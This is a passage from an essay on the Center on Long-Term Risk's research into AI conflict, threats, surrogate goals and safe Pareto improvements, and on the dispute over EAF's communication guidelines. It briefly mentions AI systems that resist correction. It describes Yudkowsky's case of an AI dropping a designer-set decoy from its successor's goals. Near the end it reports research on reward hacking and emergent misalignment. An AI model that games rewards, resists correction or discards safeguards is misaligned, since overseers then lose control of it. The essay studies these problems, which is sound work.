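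One reader replied that parts of the agenda would help with ordinary alignment too. Many alignment proposals depend on people supervising an AI, so it matters when those people believe its promises. Shah still wouldn't recommend working on those parts, but he revised his opinion to say the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.

Another reader doubted that astronomical suffering requires anyone to want it. The reader argued that if a civilisation spanning many galaxies used 0.01 per cent of its resources for simulations of nature or very realistic video games, the suffering in them could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Shah answered that he had meant only the biggest s-risks, in which someone deliberately produces suffering on a wide scale. The example is a good reason to worry about s-risks, but it doesn't strengthen the case for studying conflict, because the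 suffering in it doesn't come from conflict.

A contributor to Shah's newsletter was more favourable. The contributor worried more about AI systems that misbehave in unfamiliar situations and resist correction, but was excited about cooperation research because it seemed useful in many scenarios and for most values. Clifton and his colleagues later argued that aligned AI systems could still fight. Even if that is true, someone who has to choose one problem may reasonably start with alignment.

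### How likely are threats, and can anyone do much about them?

Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, had discussed these questions a few months before the agenda appeared, in the interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He put the chance that threats would create a significant amount of harm at around 1 per cent, rather than something like one in a million, and warned that his estimate wasn't very stable. He thought a moral mistake was a less likely cause of such harm, because the people in charge would have to get what is good almost exactly backwards.

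How much a 1 per cent chance matters depends on how bad the worst futures are compared with how good the best ones are. Christiano imagined a gamble between the best possible future and the worst, and asked how likely the best would have to be for the gamble to be as good as an empty universe. An answer of 50 per cent means the worst future is as bad as the best is good, while 99 per cent means it is 99 times as bad.

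He thought the answer most likely lay between these figures, and put a third to a half of his confidence on 50 per cent or very close to it. But he also gave some weight to moral views on which preventing the worst outcomes overrides everything else, so he thought s-risks deserved some attention, though not a large share of his own.

Wiblin suggested that s-risks might deserve more work because so few people were working on them. Christiano replied that neglect matters mainly when it makes progress easier, and he didn't think s-risks were easier to work on than alignment. He thought alignment researchers had an unusually clear account of what might go wrong, whereas threats seemed to him "quite a fuzzy kind of difficulty".

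That was a fair description in 2019. Researchers have since proved results about when bargainers would accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), so parts of the problem are now much less fuzzy. It is still unclear whether real AI systems will meet the conditions in those proofs.

Christiano was more interested in surrogate goals. The idea seemed crazy to him at first, but he became much more enthusiastic after Caspar Oesterheld submitted a version of it for a prize Christiano was awarding for AI alignment work. Christiano suggested a variant that works like a bounty. If you could convince him that your threat would have succeeded, he would give you what you would have gained, and you would never have to make the threat.

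Like surrogate goals, the bounty has the drawback of rewarding people for being able to make threats. Christiano didn't claim to know whether either idea worked and called the question incredibly complicated. He expected more from obvious measures, such as keeping people out of situations where they threaten one another. If s-risks became his priority, he would start by studying what leads people to carry out threats, which is close to what Clifton proposed.

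Christiano has stayed interested. DiGiovanni thanks him and six others for significant input on the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 SPI agenda, but adds that this doesn't imply they fully endorse its strategy.

### Yudkowsky's decoy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern about accidents led him to a similar idea. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) considers an AI whose goals contain a complete formula, V, for what people value. If an error reversed the sign of V, the AI would pursue −V and bring about whatever people consider worst. An extortionist could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective.

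One apparent solution is to add a decoy to the AI's goals. The AI would consider a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string written on it to be the worst thing that could exist. If the sign of its goals flipped, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than other ways of destroying everything. An extortionist would threaten to write the string rather than to torture anyone.

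Yudkowsky thinks this version would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would write the string unless its goals mentioned it, so it would leave the decoy out when it designed a successor. The decoy might survive if it were something that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. By this standard, Baumann's platinum sphere of an exact size is a poor choice, because nobody would make one except to threaten Alice. Baumann answers that Alice could commit to keeping her new goal.

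Yudkowsky prefers to build early AI systems for limited tasks, without giving them a full account of human values. For example, an AI's trainers could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". The AI would then learn to avoid all of these outcomes without learning which is worst. Because the very worst outcomes are a small share of what is possible, he thinks designers can stay far from them without giving up much.

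His proposal protects better against accidents than against extortion. An AI that doesn't know what its operators dread most can't give in to a threat to bring it about, but the operators still can. They would need some way to respond to such threats, so there is still reason to study surrogate goals.

### Do the models fit real AI systems?

Some early readers checked the game theory in the agenda's opening sections. One found a slip in the definition of a social dilemma, which requires mutual cooperation to be better than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited. Clifton's game of Chicken doesn't quite meet this definition because both are worth 0 on average, but the agenda's argument doesn't depend on it.

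Another reader asked why Clifton treated commitment as a more basic problem than indivisible stakes. The reader argued that if two countries can divide a territory and have no secrets, both should prefer a fair division to war and have no reason to break the agreement. Clifton admitted that the text had left out the important case, in which one country is growing stronger and will want to reopen the deal later, and promised to add it.

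A more general complaint was that threats can be useful. Laws backed by the threat of punishment leave most people better off, and some people set themselves penalties for not finishing their work. This is right, but it doesn't contradict Clifton, who had called only carried-out threats wasteful. The complaint does suggest that research that made all threats less credible could do harm.

Clifton himself raised the harder question of whether trained AI systems will behave like the players in these games at all. They might follow a mix of habits that no set of payoffs describes well, and human overseers might make them even less predictable. Parts of the agenda therefore cover experiments and human behaviour, but most of the work on SPIs still assumes agents with clear preferences who understand one another's commitments.

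In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk credits the researchers James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with a more specific version of this doubt, the worry that AI systems will base their demands on crude signals. An AI might do this because it fears a rival could exploit a more detailed response.

Oesterheld, who helped invent SPIs, has identified a gap in the argument for them. An SPI makes everyone better off than they would be under some default way of bargaining, but a player could choose something other than the default or the SPI. Suppose a country's default is worth 30 on average and an SPI raises this to 50. If a third approach would give it 60, the country has no reason to choose the SPI just because it is guaranteed to beat the default.

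DiGiovanni and his colleagues try to close the gap with SPIs that improve on any strategy. The country could then start from the approach worth 60 and improve on it. This helps, but it again requires the assumptions about players' beliefs that Faville and Finnveden question.

These objections come from people who have worked closely with CLR or thought hard about its ideas. They show that the theory gets serious criticism, but they are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks of it.

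### Must one share CLR's values?

A reader of the agenda's preface asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals, and worried that it might exclude potential allies. For example, an AI developer who loves meat might want factory farming to spread into space, and would have little reason to join a coalition against suffering. Clifton replied that he had chosen questions that are especially important for s-risks but should also be valuable to people with other priorities.

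The Center on Long-Term Risk went further in 2021 and said that making AI more cooperative was robustly valuable for anyone who wants to shape the long-run future. As evidence, it cited two research agendas with other motives, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a long May 2020 report by David Krueger and Andrew Critch, whose work on proofs of limited length had already contributed to the theory of program games.

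Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction. They argued that safety when one person delegates a task to one AI wouldn't guarantee safety when there are many people, many AI systems, or both. They listed 29 research directions and considered the possible harmful side effects of each, much as Clifton had done for his own agenda.

But Critch worries about a different kind of failure. In a 2021 essay he imagined automated companies that trade and compete with one another until they have used up resources people need to survive. The companies make no threats and may get on very well. Better bargaining between them wouldn't save the people, who aren't part of it. In CLR's scenarios the AI systems would also be better off with a settlement, so they have a reason to look for one.

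So Critch's work is good evidence that someone can care about interactions among many AI systems without a suffering-focused view, but weaker evidence for CLR's choice of problems. The same is true of the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, who discuss conflict and coercion as two of many dangers.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has another argument for people who don't share its values, based on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). CLR suggested that anyone who accepts ECL should act on a compromise between the values of many agents across the universe. It would then matter much more that AI systems, even aligned ones, cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs. But most people would first have to be persuaded of ECL, and DiGiovanni, a CLR researcher, now doubts that it should guide anyone's actions.

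### The dispute over communication guidelines

Differences in values caused a more bitter argument over what people should say in public. In March 2019, Vollmer, Torges and two colleagues at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessors, wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for people who discuss the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective. They feared that a reader of such discussions might decide to cause human extinction.

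They thought this was most likely for someone with three beliefs:

- the future will probably contain more bad than good;
- people should do whatever they calculate to be best, even if almost everyone else objects;
- people should take their ideas literally and pursue them in unconventional ways.

Vollmer and colleagues already argued against the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so they asked writers to do less to promote the first. They recommended discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall, in academic publications as well as blogs and talks. They asked anyone who did discuss the larger question to include some of the best opposing arguments, and suggested sending riskier texts to other researchers privately.

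The guidelines don't call for lying, and Vollmer and colleagues wanted honesty to take priority over cooperation if the two conflicted. They also expected their own community to benefit. The advantages they listed included regular retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote matching advice for people who focus on extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He recommended acknowledging that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and gave conflict between AGI systems as one possible reason. He also asked writers to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the high value of creating many happy future generations. 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several prominent philosophers endorsed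 this writing advice, but that doesn't mean they agreed with CLR about priorities.

In July 2019, the month of Beckstead's final version, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead and one other staff member investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work because such speculative, suffering-focused research could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

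Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, objected to the whole arrangement in an October 2019 essay, describing it as an attempt to suppress ideas behind the scenes (Knutsson, 2019). EAF was discouraging people from defending a pessimistic view that Beckstead's own philosophical work opposed, and recommending that they cite Beckstead's dissertation. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that there might have been no grant without the guidelines.

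Knutsson gave an example from his own experience. After a journal accepted his paper on whether certain moral theories imply that one should destroy the world and replace its inhabitants, Stefan Torges of EAF asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't pursue it. Knutsson said he didn't think anyone at EAF had bad intentions, but he thought that such requests, from an organisation with money to give, conflict with the freedom to pursue ideas.

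He also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Classical utilitarianism can imply that it would be right to kill everyone if happier beings took their place, and the philosophers who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines had done a lot to promote such theories. If dangerous implications are a reason to say less about a theory, the same should apply to classical utilitarianism. This is a good point, although Beckstead had also asked his own side to draw attention to ideas that discourage extremism.

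At the end of October, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. According to him, it replied only that it had nothing to add to its public page. Knutsson asked Torges similar questions in November, but Torges said he couldn't share more and later declined to continue the exchange.

The Effective Altruism Foundation published both sets of guidelines in December 2019. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published them sooner. It also said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Nobody has shown that the guidelines were a condition of the grant.

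One reader of EAF's announcement thought the exchange was unequal. The reader argued that Beckstead was asking little of people who hope for a flourishing future, since they already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values. EAF replied that balanced writing is more convincing, that most of the feedback had been positive, and that it would revise or drop the guidelines if they didn't work.

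Vollmer and colleagues had a serious reason to be careful, since even one violent reader could do terrible harm. But if scholars avoid a conclusion for this reason, readers can't tell whether the scholars reject it or are keeping quiet about it.

Clifton's agenda, which CLR began posting that same December, is almost entirely about practical ways to prevent conflict and doesn't argue that the future will be bad. This is consistent with the guidelines, but someone trying to interest as many AI researchers as possible would probably have written it the same way, so it is hard to say whether the guidelines influenced the agenda.

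### Who has taken up the work?

CLR presented its ideas to leading AI groups from the beginning. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers, including some from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These scores are good, but people who accept an invitation to a workshop on preventing the worst outcomes are probably more sympathetic to CLR's ideas than their colleagues are.

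In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several university research centres. The invitations suggest curiosity about its work, but none of these groups is known to have made AI conflict a priority as a result. Some former summer fellows later worked at safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, where they may have passed on some of CLR's concerns.

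The agenda has had a minor role in teaching. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the opening sections of Clifton's agenda in its recorded course readings. Those sections explain cooperation failures and questions of strategy, so a student could read them without encountering program games or surrogate goals. Their inclusion in a course also doesn't show that the teachers agree with them.

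The response to CLR's language-model research has been much stronger. According to CLR, OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up on it, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevents both reward hacking and the wider misalignment that can result from it. CLR can't take all the credit, since Truthful AI led the first study of emergent misalignment and Anthropic did some of its inoculation work at the same time as CLR.

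AI companies prefer this research because they can test whether CLR's result holds for their own systems. They can fine-tune a model on a small set of examples and ask it some questions. If the result holds, they have a problem with a product they already sell. By contrast, no company can stage a standoff between two superintelligent systems, and the SPI agenda proposes precautions against a situation that may never arise.

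CLR believes that others who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly share its enthusiasm for SPIs. That group is very small, and most of its members were already worried about the problem SPIs are meant to solve. Anthropic's interest in inoculation prompting is more independent, but Anthropic is interested in it as a way to train better-behaved models. A company could use the method on every model it makes without considering how those models would bargain with a rival's models.
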